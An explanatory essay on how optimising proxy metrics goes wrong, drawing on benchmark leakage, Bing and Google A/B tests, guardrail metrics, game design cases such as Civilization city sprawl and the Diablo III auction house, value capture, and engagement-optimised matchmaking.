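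Control over a test matters most when the training data could include it. ImageNet's answers were public, so its reliability depended on researchers not training on them. Kaggle kept the answers secret, but a company that runs its own model receives the questions whenever someone tests it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) therefore recommends treating a test as leaked once anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. Under that rule, organisers would need new questions for every round and would have to test all competing models at about the same time. To compare a later model with earlier ones, they would have to run them all again, if the earlier ones were still available.

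## A search engine whose metrics rose when its results got worse

A bug once made Microsoft's search engine, Bing, show very poor results to some of its users, who then searched more and brought in more money. Bing's executives judged progress largely by searches and revenue, so engineers who chose changes by those numbers alone would have had a reason to keep the bug.

The bug occurred in an A/B test, or online controlled experiment. In such a test, a company randomly splits users into two groups, shows one the existing product (the control) and the other a changed version (the treatment), and compares how they behave. Because the split is random, a clear difference between large groups is probably due to the change. The company decides in advance which metric will determine whether to launch, or "ship", the new version.

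Unlike benchmarks, A/B tests observe real people using the real product. But the tests are short, and someone still has to choose the metric. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 tests a year, most lasting between three days and three months. Running so many tests puts a lot of optimisation pressure on whichever metric decides them.

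### Why worse results raised both numbers

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that the bug raised distinct queries per user by over 10 per cent and revenue per user by over 30 per cent. People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked more ads, because the ads now looked more relevant than the ordinary results.

One of Bing's main long-term goals was query share, its share of all the searches people make on any search engine. Bing could easily count its own queries, so Kohavi and colleagues broke that number down:

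queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Bad results affect the three factors at different speeds. Suppose a search engine with 1,000 users starts showing everyone bad results:

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
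| Month 1 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 22,770 |
| Month 3 | 1,000 | 9 | 2.3 | 20,700 |
| Month 6 | 950 | 8 | 2.3 | 17,480 |

Queries per session rise at once, because people have to rephrase their searches. Sessions per user fall slowly, as people get into the habit of looking elsewhere. The total number of queries is up 14 per cent in the first month and down 13 per cent by the sixth, so a two-week test would show only the increase.

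### A test with deliberately bad results

These figures are invented, but Microsoft researchers observed a similar pattern when they deliberately made search results worse. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) gave about half of 2.2 million users an older, inferior ranking for 47 days. They did not name the search engine, but Sigerson and colleagues identify it as Bing.

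On the first day, the treatment group made over 2 per cent more queries per session than the control group, a difference far too large to be chance. Sessions per user rose for three days and then began to fall, but the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Over the whole test, the treatment group used the search engine on only 0.3 per cent fewer days than the control group.

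That average understates the effect, because the old ranking often left the top few results unchanged. Song and colleagues therefore picked out about 450 queries for which human raters had found the top three results much worse. They followed roughly 5,000 people in the treatment group who first made one of these queries after the third week. Those people made more queries than similar people in the control group for six or seven days, and then fewer. Their daily sessions dropped by about 5 per cent at first and by as much as 20 per cent later. They also began to trust the search engine only with easy searches. Searches for a particular website, such as "facebook", rose from around 40 per cent of their queries to as much as 64 per cent.

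### Why Bing chose sessions per user

Kohavi and colleagues recommended sessions per user as the key metric to increase, because satisfied users come back more often. The other two factors were unsuitable. Experimenters fix the number of users in each group when they design the test, so it can't be used to measure the effect of the change. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a fall may mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues wanted to minimise this number only when people completed their task.

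Sessions per user is still a proxy. Someone who returns three times to finish the same research adds three sessions, and Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks but had no good way to identify them. But sessions per user is harder to raise by making the product worse. They treated revenue similarly to the guardrails described earlier, in that Bing should try to increase it, but not at the expense of sessions per user.

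A surprising rise in revenue can be harmless. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for ad titles on Bing that made so much money within hours that it set off an automatic alert. Such alerts usually indicate a serious bug, such as billing advertisers twice, but this increase was real. The layout raised revenue by 12 per cent, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, and repeated tests found no significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Both a billing bug and a better layout would raise revenue, so Bing needed the other metrics to tell them apart.

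### How Google measured the cost of showing more ads

Google faced a similar problem with ad load, the number of ads on a page. More ads bring more clicks at first, but people who see too many poor ones may learn to ignore them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. If a site shows 20 per cent more ads and each ad is as likely as before to get a click, clicks rise by 20 per cent. If people later become 25 per cent less likely to click on each ad, the site gets 10 per cent fewer clicks than it did originally (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9).

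Running the test for longer doesn't isolate this loss, because the immediate effect of the extra ads also changes with the season and with other updates to the site. Even a small change can hide the effect of what users have learned. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate them.

One method is to end the experiment with a period in which both groups see the same pages. If the group that used to see more ads now clicks less, the difference must come from its earlier experience. But the researchers learn nothing until the treatment ends, which may take months.

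The other method gives results while the experiment is still running. Google identifies users by cookies, small files that websites store in a browser. One group of cookies gets the extra ads every day. Each day, the researchers also pick a fresh group from a large pool that otherwise gets the usual number of ads, and show it the extra ads for that day only. Both groups see the same ads on the same day, but only the first group is used to the extra ads, so any difference in clicking reflects what people have learned.

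Hohnhold and colleagues used this method to follow ten changes to the ad system. Users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. It depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) defines ad quality as the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it leads to. The team used this finding to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements. They had few data points because each one required a study of about three months. They also found changes to the page's design much harder to predict than changes to the ads.

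As a result, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear in 2011, giving more weight to whether users are satisfied after clicking. It also cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50 per cent over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business.

Audio ads also do more harm than a short test would suggest. For *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), Goli, Huang and colleagues divided almost 35 million listeners to the music service Pandora into nine groups and kept each at a fixed level of advertising for 21 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

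These results don't show that every platform has too many ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) analysed a nine-year experiment on Facebook. They concluded that either users mind the ads fairly little or the ads' benefits, such as helping people discover products, make up for the annoyance.

### One metric to decide, others to guard

Teams that run A/B tests call the deciding metric the overall evaluation criterion, or OEC. Kohavi and colleagues define it as a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective. It can be a single number, such as revenue per user, or a weighted combination of metrics. Bing's OEC weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other measures of user experience, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi's book. The weights matter because a large enough gain in one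 metric can offset a loss in another.

Teams prevent that kind of trade-off by separately checking each of several guardrail metrics, such as app crashes and calls to customer service. Optimizely's *Understanding and implementing guardrail metrics* describes a hypothetical shop testing a new checkout page to increase the share of visitors who buy something. The shop would get an alert if the average order fell by more than 10 per cent, if over 75 per cent of shoppers abandoned their baskets, or if support requests rose by more than 25 per cent.

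Teams also have to decide what counts as passing. A test that finds no significant fall may have too few users to detect one. Some teams therefore use a non-inferiority test, in which the data must show that the metric has not fallen by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 1 per cent, and the team measures a fall of 0.5 per cent, give or take 0.2. The change passes, although it almost certainly did some harm. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends also testing directly for a fall, which protects against margins set too wide.

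### Slow metrics and false alarms

The metrics closest to the goal are often the hardest to measure. Experimenters normally expect a longer test to give a more precise answer, because more users take part. Kohavi and colleagues found that this doesn't work for sessions per user. The margin of error, as a percentage of the average, is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation ÷ mean) ÷ √(number of users).

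As the weeks pass, heavy users keep adding sessions while occasional users don't, so the standard deviation grows faster than the mean. This cancels out most of the benefit of the extra users. Over 31 days, the margin of error changed by less than 10 per cent. Putting more users into the test each day reduces the margin, but halving it takes four times as many, and those users are then unavailable for some other tests.

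Harm can also outlast the test. In another case at Bing, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later. Because Bing was reusing the same groups of users in new tests, the old bug could distort the results of unrelated experiments. Kohavi and colleagues recommended reshuffling users before each test.

Guardrails have the opposite weakness. A team with many of them will often get false alarms. Under the rule in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), a change ships only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail passes. If the guardrails are independent and a harmless change has a 95 per cent chance of passing each one, its chance of passing them all is 60 per cent with 10 guardrails (0.95 to the tenth power) and 36 per cent with 20. To raise the chance with 20 guardrails to 80 per cent, the team would need a 98.9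 per cent chance of passing each one, which would take roughly 40 per cent more users in a standard non-inferiority test.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* advises against correcting for multiple guardrail tests the way statisticians often do, by demanding stronger evidence from each. Stronger evidence of safety is harder to get, so even more harmless changes would fail. Spotify reports in *What is a Guardrail Metric?* that it rolls back 42 per cent of its experiments after guardrails detect a problem, and presents these rollbacks as preventing real harm. Many probably did, but some of the changes may have been harmless.

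### Choosing proxies from past experiments

Sigerson and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the specialists thought changes rarely look good in the short run and turn out bad in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95 per cent of 200 tests. The simplest proxy is an early reading of the company's long-run metric, and it is often hard to improve on.

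The exceptions were mostly changes to content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing tests. The Bing bug belongs with the changes to content quality. Facebook stopped penalising some low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Sigerson and colleagues caution that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies also tend to stop very bad tests early, so they seldom see the long-term effects.

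A company with many past tests can check which proxy would have led to the best decisions. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) uses clickbait to explain why a naive check is misleading. Keen users click more and also keep their subscriptions longer. If one group in a test happens to contain more keen users, clicks and retention will both be higher in that group, and clicks will look like a good proxy for retention even though adding clickbait doesn't make anyone stay.

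Their solution is to split the users in each old test into two groups, pick the winning version using one group and measure its benefit in the other. This works much like Kaggle's hidden test sets. Chou and colleagues applied it to 123 tests at Netflix and estimated that a new decision rule, based partly on a better proxy, would have increased the total gain in the company's main metric by 33 per cent. The result fell slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the rule was easy to implement and Netflix adopted it. *PROXIMA* (2026) adds that a reliable proxy should lead to the right decisions for every type of user, since one that works well on average can still fail for some groups.

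Companies can also combine a proxy with the metric they care about. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, did this for a Netflix programme that wanted people to play more titles. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays, but less closely tied to long-term engagement. Chou calculated the best weights from 15 past tests:

| Users in each group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
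|---|---|---|
| Under about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

Clicks are the better guide in a small test, where the measurement of plays is mostly noise, but a large test measures plays well enough for the team to rely mainly on them. Chou's simulations also show that if a team uses an imperfect proxy alone, then among changes that do nothing for the main metric, the share that wrongly pass rises as the test grows, because a big test can detect even a tiny real rise in the proxy. With the blended metric, that share falls as the test grows and the weight shifts to plays.

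All these methods assume that future changes will resemble past ones. A proxy learned from tests of notifications may be badly wrong for tests of search rankings. It can also fail once a team starts aiming at it. One specialist at the workshop described a company that finds people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without giving anyone a better reason to be there on day 60.

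## Players who pursue the most efficient strategy and enjoy the game less

In video games, the person who over-optimises is often the one who suffers. Most games measure progress in points, levels or equipment, and players chase these even though their goal is to enjoy themselves. If the quickest way to progress is dull, many players take it anyway and end up bored.

Soren Johnson, who co-designed Civilization III and led the design of Civilization IV, wrote in "Water Finds a Crack" (Game Developer, *GD Column 17*, 2011) that "given the opportunity, players will optimize the fun out of a game." The title was a saying on the Civilization team, meaning that players will find any hole in a game's design and exploit it repeatedly.

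### Why players choose the dull route

Raph Koster, another game designer, had argued some years earlier in *Austin Game Conference 2003 Keynote Theory of Fun* (2003) that players who want to advance always try to optimise what they are doing. They make the game as predictable as they can, and a predictable game is boring.

Johnson adds that players undervalue their own time. They drift towards any way of playing that offers small, steady rewards at little or no risk, however long it takes. In the role-playing game Morrowind, repeating any activity improves the matching skill, so players spent hours running into a wall to raise their Athletics. The rewards feel good at first, but players gradually have less fun per minute.

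In Civilization III, cutting down a forest gave the nearest city 10 units of production, and after a certain discovery, players could replant the forest. The best strategy, called "lumberjacking", was therefore to have workers plant and fell trees on every square of the empire for the rest of the game. A player who has learned a trick like this finds it hard to go back to playing without it, and in games against other people, anyone who refuses to use such tricks falls behind.

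Sometimes designers can remove the reward for tedious work. Suppose a civilisation produces 21 units of research a turn and the next technology costs 100. After five turns it has 105, and the early Civilization games threw the extra five away. Careful players adjusted their taxes to avoid the waste, and visited every city every turn to prevent similar losses of food and production. Civilization IV carried the surplus over to the next project. Players lost very little from the change, although Johnson admits that managing the surplus was a "somewhat interesting sub-game".

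### City sprawl in Civilization

It was much harder to stop players from building too many cities. In Civilization, the proxy is the strength of the player's empire, which decides who wins. A city uses one square of land for each unit of its population, plus the square it stands on, which requires no population. Fifty cities of size 2 and five cities of size 20 both have a total population of 100, but the small cities use 150 squares and the large ones use 105, so the small cities use 43 per cent more land.

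Players call this strategy "infinite city sleaze". It made even the highest difficulty levels easy to beat, but players had to manage as many as 100 cities. It also took away choice, because one strategy was always best and players knew it. Johnson recalls that players were aware they were breaking the game and often couldn't stop themselves.

The sequels added rules to discourage extra cities. Civilization III reduced their output through corruption and waste. Civilization IV charged maintenance for each city, at a rate that rose with the total number, so expanding too early ruined a player's economy. Civilization V made large empires unhappy. In 2011, Johnson wrote that the maintenance charge had ended the strategy "at long last".

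Johnson later became much more critical of all three. In the Designer Notes for Old World, a historical strategy game released in 2021, Johnson writes that none of these systems was fun or meant to be. They slowed players down in unpleasant ways, yet having more cities was still always better. They also punished players for building an empire in a game about building empires. One player in *Why was maintenance made more crippling than Civ 3's corruption?*, a fan forum thread, disliked all three penalties, finding maintenance worse early in the game and corruption worse later.

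Old World uses a constraint instead of a penalty. The game marks a limited number of city sites on the map at the start, and players can't build cities anywhere else. Johnson credits the idea to Master of Orion, a space game that never had the problem because its maps contain a fixed number of planets. Players can still expand each city's territory by choosing where to build, so a large empire remains worth having.

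Fixing the city sites took away a puzzle that many players loved. Civilization fans post "dot maps" to compare possible arrangements of cities, and fixed sites leave them much less to compare. Johnson expected the change to be controversial but thought it was worth making. One reader of the notes replied that they had found the sites jarring at first but had come to like them.

### The rest system in World of Warcraft

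World of Warcraft is an online role-playing game in which characters gain experience points by killing monsters and completing quests. Experience points are the proxy, and a player who wants a lot of them can kill monsters for twelve hours at a stretch. The developer, Blizzard Entertainment, wanted people to play for a few hours at a time.

Engadget's *Rob Pardo speaks about Blizzard game design* (2010) reports an account by Pardo, then Blizzard's head of game design, of a change to how players earned experience. In an early test version, players began a session earning experience at the full rate, which gradually fell to 50 per cent. They hated it. Blizzard then doubled the experience needed to reach the top level and had the rate start at 200 per cent and fall to 100. Players approved, even though levelling took as long as before. For example, if a level used to take 1,000 points and a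 character earned 100 an hour at the full rate and 50 at the reduced rate, it took 10 hours or 20. With 2,000 points to earn at 200 or 100 an hour, it still takes 10 hours or 20.

Psychology of Games' *Framing and World of Warcraft’s Rest System* (2010) presents this as an example of framing, in which people respond differently to the same facts depending on how someone describes them. In GameBanshee's *World of Warcraft*, another Blizzard developer also calls the old and new versions the "exact same system".

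According to Engadget's *WoW Archivist* (2014), the first version of the rest system appears to have already included a bonus. Well-rested characters earned 200 per cent of the normal experience for a kill, fatigued ones 50 per cent and exhausted ones 25 per cent. Recovering from exhaustion took eight hours at an inn. Blizzard removed the two penalty levels in the next update and simplified the system again in the one after that. Before these changes, a well-rested character earned eight times as much per kill as an exhausted one. Afterwards, it earned at most twice as much as a tired one. Players may have preferred the new system partly because it was more lenient.

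The new description did not please everyone either. In *Rest State*, a forum post from the test period, Bolty (2004) agreed with a complaint that when characters start out rested, every lower rest level feels like a penalty.

Blizzard kept the system. Daylea's guide *Rested XP*, updated in May 2026, describes a bonus that builds up while the player is away, and faster if the character is left in an inn or a capital city. The change clearly made the rule acceptable. It is less clear whether it led to shorter sessions, and Pardo's account includes no figures on that. Once the bonus runs out, players earn experience from killing monsters at the same rate in the twelfth hour as in the sixth.

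### The Diablo III auction house

In Blizzard's Diablo games, players kill monsters for randomly dropped weapons and armour, which they use to kill stronger monsters. Better equipment is the proxy, and the fun comes from fighting for it. Players of Diablo II had bought items through unofficial websites, where fraud was common. Diablo III, released in 2012, therefore came with two official auction houses, one for the game's gold and one for real money. In *Diablo III Auction House Update*, Hight writes that Blizzard's main aim was convenient and secure trading.

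According to MCV's *Former Diablo III director*, Blizzard expected the auction houses to reduce fraud and provide a service that players wanted. It also expected prices to limit how many items changed hands and only a small share of players to take part, but those two predictions were wrong. Jay Wilson, who had directed the game, told a conference in 2013 that nearly everyone used one auction house or the other. MCV reports that he put regular use at over 50 per cent, while Biessener (2013), in *Diablo III Director Admits Auction House Mistakes*, reports nearly half. Wilson thought the gold version did more damage than the real-money one because more people used it.

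Buying was efficient because it pooled everyone's finds. Suppose a player finds an excellent item once every 50 hours, and one in ten suits the player's character. Without trading, a useful find takes 500 hours on average. With an auction house, the player can sell the first excellent item and buy an equally good one that fits, which takes 50 hours. But items that players found themselves then meant little to them, as Wilson acknowledged in GamesRadar's *Diablo III's auction houses "hurt the game," ex-director says*, because they could easily buy something better.

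Kevin Martens, the lead content designer, gave a similar explanation to Bailey in *Diablo III interview lead designers reflect on their mistakes*. Players do whatever is most efficient, and the auction house had made trading the best way to get items. "It stole people's reward curve," Martens said. People who bought strong equipment skipped the gradual improvement that would have kept them interested, and got bored too quickly.

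Closing the auction house would not have fixed all of Diablo III's problems. Josh Mosqueira, who took over as director, said in PCGamesN's *It took 20 minutes for Blizzard to decide* that players "started playing the auction house and not the game" because Blizzard had made good items so rare and the hardest level so difficult. In a 2015 conference talk, quoted in Kotaku Australia's *Original Diablo III Encouraged Players To Farm Pottery, Blizzard Admits* (2015), Mosqueira recalled playing a Barbarian for 104 hours before finding a legendary item, the best kind. It was a quiver, which a Barbarian can't use. He also said that the best heroes in the game smashed pots for the items inside because this was easier and more efficient than fighting monsters.

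Blizzard closed both auction houses on 18 March 2014. Hight said in the announcement that they undermined the core of the game, which was to "kill monsters to get cool loot". Mosqueira had proposed the closure at a meeting about smaller adjustments, and Blizzard's leaders agreed within 20 minutes. Martens said the team had realised its mistake earlier but couldn't close the auction houses until players had a better way to get items, because they would otherwise have gone back to unofficial traders or gone without good equipment.

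The replacement was a set of rules called Loot 2.0. HotHardware's *Diablo III* reports that the rules made good items more common and matched most of them to the finder's type of character. In the example above, a player who didn't trade would then find a useful item almost as often as once every 50 hours, so buying would have little advantage.

Players lost most of their freedom to trade, because they could share the best items only with people who had been in the same party, and only for two hours. *Diablo 2 vs Diablo 3*, a thread on Blizzard's forum, quotes the designer Travis Day as saying that the restrictions were meant to help players feel good about earning their items. Players may also have lost some security. In GameBanshee's *Diablo III*, a report from before the auction house closed, Mosqueira said that safe trading was still working well and that hackers broke into far more accounts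 in regions without one.

Reviewers liked the result. PC Gamer's *Diablo 3's lead producer talks patch 2.0, community feedback* describes falling out of love with the game and then finding it fresher than at any time since its release, but credits the Loot 2.0 update. Since Blizzard planned the two changes together, it is hard to say how much closing the auction house contributed. The console version had no auction house, but it also had more generous loot, so it doesn't settle the question either.

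### Players who like to optimise

Many people play Civilization to find the most efficient strategy. Johnson (2006), in *One Civ, Many Worlds*, describes monthly contests in which hundreds of fans start from the same saved game and compete for awards such as the fastest cultural victory and "Biggest Score Milker". Another group bans certain moves, such as constructing scientific buildings, so that its members have to work out new strategies.

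Even city sprawl can be relaxing. A reader of the Game Developer column replied that they had used sprawl in Alpha Centauri, a related game, to avoid tedious management. They looked after four or five great cities and deliberately neglected the other 200.

In some games, efficiency is the interesting part. Players in Factorio build automated factories, and the efficient way to do a boring job is usually to design a production line for it. Speedrunners compete to finish a game as quickly as possible, and they keep separate rankings for runs with and without certain glitches. Optimising a factory means solving one new problem after another, whereas a player works out the lumberjacking trick in a minute and then repeats it for the rest of the game.

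Designers therefore disagree about how far to intervene. TheGamer's *Players Optimize Fun Out Of Games* quotes Sid Meier, who created Civilization, as saying that designers have a responsibility to protect players from themselves. Johnson tried this in Civilization III, where players used to reload a saved game whenever they lost a battle. His team stored the game's random numbers in the saved file, so that the battle would turn out the same way after reloading. Some players were grateful that the temptation was gone, others missed being able to change the result, and a few thought the game was cheating. The team eventually let players turn the feature off, but left it on by default.

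*Boring Tactics* (gangles.ca, 2021) is a player's account of habitually reloading after every mistake until the action game Deathloop limited saving. The player then had to improvise when a plan went wrong, began using weapons they had neglected for years, and enjoyed the game a lot. They doubted that incentives alone would have been enough, because they would still have been tempted to reload. An optional save limit might not have helped either, because the player would have had to choose it.

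### Evidence on enjoyment

Most of the evidence that efficient strategies made these games less fun comes from designers' recollections and players' complaints. Forum posters are unlikely to be typical players, and designers may remember a successful fix as tidier than it was, as Pardo seems to have done. Wilson's figures measure how many people used the auction houses but not how they felt about them. Biessener reports that Blizzard had no data on how many players loved or hated the system, and that over three million people were still logging in every month.

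In explaining these changes, neither Johnson nor the Blizzard developers cite a study that measured players' enjoyment before and after. An A/B test could compare the game with and without the efficient but dull strategy and ask both groups how much they were enjoying it. Hours played, a popular metric among game studios, would be a poor substitute because grinding takes a long time. Players could easily spend more hours on the worse version, much as Bing's bug led users to search more.

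Some players do have this problem, though. The gangles.ca writer describes it from experience, and a reader of the Game Developer column replied that discovering an overpowered air-force strategy had somewhat ruined Alpha Centauri for them. It is unclear how common the problem is.

### Value capture outside games

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen regards clear scores as one of the pleasures of games. In ordinary life, people's values are complicated and often conflict, and it can be hard to tell whether one has lived up to them. In a game, players know exactly what they should be doing and how well they have done it. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, calls games "an existential balm" because of this clarity, though the goals are artificial and the relief is temporary.

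Outside games, an equally clear score can displace a person's original values. Nguyen calls this value capture and defines it as what happens when a person or group has rich, subtle or still developing values, their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, typically a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions unmodified. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a shorter description from an interview about Nguyen's book *The Score*: "the simplified version takes over".

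One of Nguyen's relatives went on holiday to Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a larger example in American law schools. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants often considered what they wanted from a legal career and looked for a school to match. Afterwards, most tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor local communities, because they lost donations and applicants when they fell in the rankings. The administrators may have kept their old values and merely responded to incentives,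 but the students, in Nguyen's view, had adopted the ranking as their own idea of what was best.

People who use a proxy avoid value capture if they stay in control of it. Someone who wants to feel healthier might set a daily step target, check after a few months whether their body feels any better, and change or drop the target if it doesn't. A Civilization player who tries hard to win but gives up a strategy once it becomes tedious uses the score this way. The players who "couldn't stop themselves" from building more cities look closer to value capture, at least for the length of a game.

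Nguyen argues that better metrics wouldn't solve the problem with the step count and the ranking, because an institution needs a measure that thousands of people can apply in the same way, and such a measure can't be adapted to one person's life. Even people who adopt these scores freely can end up with values that fit them badly. But Nguyen doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. It gives people motivation and an easy way to explain themselves, and for some shared projects, such as vaccination, a simple common target is worth having despite what it leaves out.

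Nguyen's own case was rock climbing, where most beginners try to work their way up a standard scale of difficulty. Some climbers thrive on this, but it made Nguyen miserable. Nguyen started looking for elegant climbs instead, tried to do them with as much control as possible, and came home from climbing trips happy.

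## Live games tuned for engagement and revenue

Like players, game studios can over-optimise. Many run live games, which they keep changing after release. They test the changes on players and tend to keep those that bring people back or increase spending. Return visits and spending often rise because the game has improved, but they can also rise because players don't want to break a daily streak or because they press the wrong button and buy a costume by accident.

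### What studios measure

Daily active users are the people who play on a given day. Day-1 retention is the share of new players who play again the day after they start, and day-30 retention is the share who play 30 days after they start. Suppose 10,000 people start a game on 1 March. If 4,000 of them play on 2 March and 600 play on 31 March, day-1 retention is 40 per cent and day-30 retention is 6 per cent. Revenue per user is the income from a period divided by the number of people who played in that period, including those who paid nothing.

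Studios use A/B tests to raise these numbers, as search engines do. A studio might give half its new players a reward that grows each day they log in and resets if they miss a day. If day-30 retention is 6.6 per cent in that half and 6 per cent in the other, the studio keeps the reward and moves on to the next test.

The effects of small changes compound. Fifty changes that each raise revenue per user by 0.5 per cent raise it by 28 per cent in total. If each change also makes the game 0.5 per cent less enjoyable, enjoyment falls by 22 per cent. All fifty changes would still pass a guardrail metric that allows a 1 per cent fall in enjoyment per test.

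### Choosing opponents so that fewer players quit

In competitive online games, a program called a matchmaker chooses each player's opponents. Matchmakers usually pair players of similar skill, on the assumption that people enjoy a fair contest. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) proposed pairing players so that as few as possible would stop playing. Most of the team worked at the games company Electronic Arts.

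In one of the company's games, 5.1 per cent of players stopped playing for at least a week after three losses in a row, compared with 3.7 per cent after three wins. The share was lowest, at about 2.7 per cent, after sequences such as two losses followed by a win.

The method first uses skill ratings to estimate how likely each player is to win, lose or draw against each possible opponent. A second model estimates how likely the player is to quit after each of those results, given their recent matches. The matchmaker uses these estimates to calculate the combined risk of quitting for every possible pair of players. It then pairs all the waiting players in the way that gives the lowest total risk.

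Suppose four players are waiting. From strongest to weakest, they are Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev. A player wins 60 per cent of matches against someone one place below, 70 per cent against someone two places below, and 80 per cent against someone three places below. There are no draws.

| Player | Risk of quitting after a win | Risk of quitting after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, who has just lost three matches | 10% | 50% |
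| Ben | 20% | 30% |
| Cleo | 20% | 40% |
| Dev | 20% | 20% |

If Ana plays Dev, her risk of quitting is 18 per cent (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50). Dev's is 20 per cent whatever happens, so the line between them carries 38 points of risk. The same sum for every pair gives three possible totals:

| Pairs | First pair | Second pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana–Ben and Cleo–Dev | 52 | 48 | 100 |
| Ana–Cleo and Ben–Dev | 56 | 43 | 99 |
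| Ana–Dev and Ben–Cleo | 38 | 56 | 94 |

A matchmaker that pairs by skill would choose the first row, and on average one of the four players would quit. The engagement-optimised matchmaker chooses the third row, which reduces the average to 0.94. Ana, who is close to quitting, gets a match she will probably win. In this example, the most loyal player, Dev, gets the worst match. He will lose it four times out of five, and the matchmaker gives it to him because he keeps playing even when he loses.

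Twenty players can form over 650 million different sets of pairs, but known algorithms find the best set without checking them all.

### What the simulation found

Chen and colleagues built a simulation from 36.9 million real matches. They ran 10,000 rounds for each of five pool sizes and calculated the average number of players who would play again within eight hours.

| Players in the pool | Paired by skill | Paired at random | Paired to minimise quitting | Change from skill pairing |
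|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5 | 51.8 | 51.9 | −1.2% |
| 200 | 104.0 | 104.0 | 104.2 | +0.3% |
| 300 | 156.1 | 156.1 | 157.5 | +0.9% |
| 400 | 207.4 | 207.1 | 209.4 | +0.9% |
| 500 | 259.2 | 259.7 | 261.2 | +0.8% |

The last column comes from the counts in the paper, although the paper's text gives the largest gain as 1.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that an average gain of 0.7 per cent a round would grow to 15 per cent over 20 rounds. But only about 52 per cent of the simulated players continued after each round. If every player had that same chance of continuing, about two in a million would remain after 20 rounds, so a 15 per cent gain would add very few people.

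The simulation also used the same model to choose the pairs and to decide who quit, so the matchmaker's predictions were bound to be right. This makes the poor result with 100 players puzzling, though Chen and colleagues suspect it was due to randomness. In a live game, the predictions could fail because losing may not be what makes players quit. Tired players, for example, may lose more and also stop sooner, in which case arranging a win for them won't keep them playing.

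Chen and colleagues worked out when fair matches are best for retention. If the risk of quitting depends only on the next result, pairing equals is the best policy when

risk after a win + risk after a loss > 2 × risk after a draw,

because, in their model, equal players draw more often. If the inequality points the other way, pairing equals is the worst policy. In the game they simulated, however, about a fifth of matches were draws regardless of the skill gap, so pairing equals could not produce more of them. That probably helps explain why skill pairing did no better than random pairing in most of the pools.

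The model also did not distinguish a narrow defeat from a thrashing in the upcoming match. Avoiding thrashings is one of the main reasons to match players by skill, so the simulation was a poor test of whether fairness matters.

Chen and colleagues point out that a studio could use the same method to maximise playing time or spending. The paper does not show that Electronic Arts or anyone else used the method in a live game.

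### Activision loosens its matchmaking

Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) explains that the matchmaker for its Call of Duty shooting games prioritises a good connection and a short wait, and treats skill as one of several further factors. In early 2024, the company tested looser skill-matching rules on half of its North American players in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III and kept the normal rules for the other half.

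After a month, Activision sorted players into ten equal groups by skill. In all but the top group, fewer people returned within 14 days than in the control half, though Activision concedes that the effect "may appear small". Quitting mid-match rose for 80 per cent of players, and matches won by more than 30 points became more common for everyone. The top tenth of players returned more often, quit less and got more kills per minute.

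Activision expects these losses of players to compound. If the weakest players leave, the next weakest become easy targets and start to leave too, until even players who used to be among the best are losing. This is plausible, but a one-month test can't confirm it.

The company also tried tightening the skill rules. Quitting fell for 90 per cent of players, and weaker players did better, but the strongest had a worse time. Activision did not adopt the change, saying it wanted a balance. A studio that judged the test only by average quit rate would have made the change.

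Many players dislike skill matching anyway. According to PC Gamer's *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players*, they want more varied matches, including some they dominate and some they lose badly. As the headline indicates, the company had not told players about the test. Strong players gained from looser matching, so they have a reason to prefer it, but the test can't show whether they are the ones complaining.

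Some players may also see a run of losses as proof that a matchmaker is manipulating them. Activision points out that if every match were perfectly even, about 3 per cent of players would still lose five in a row by chance.

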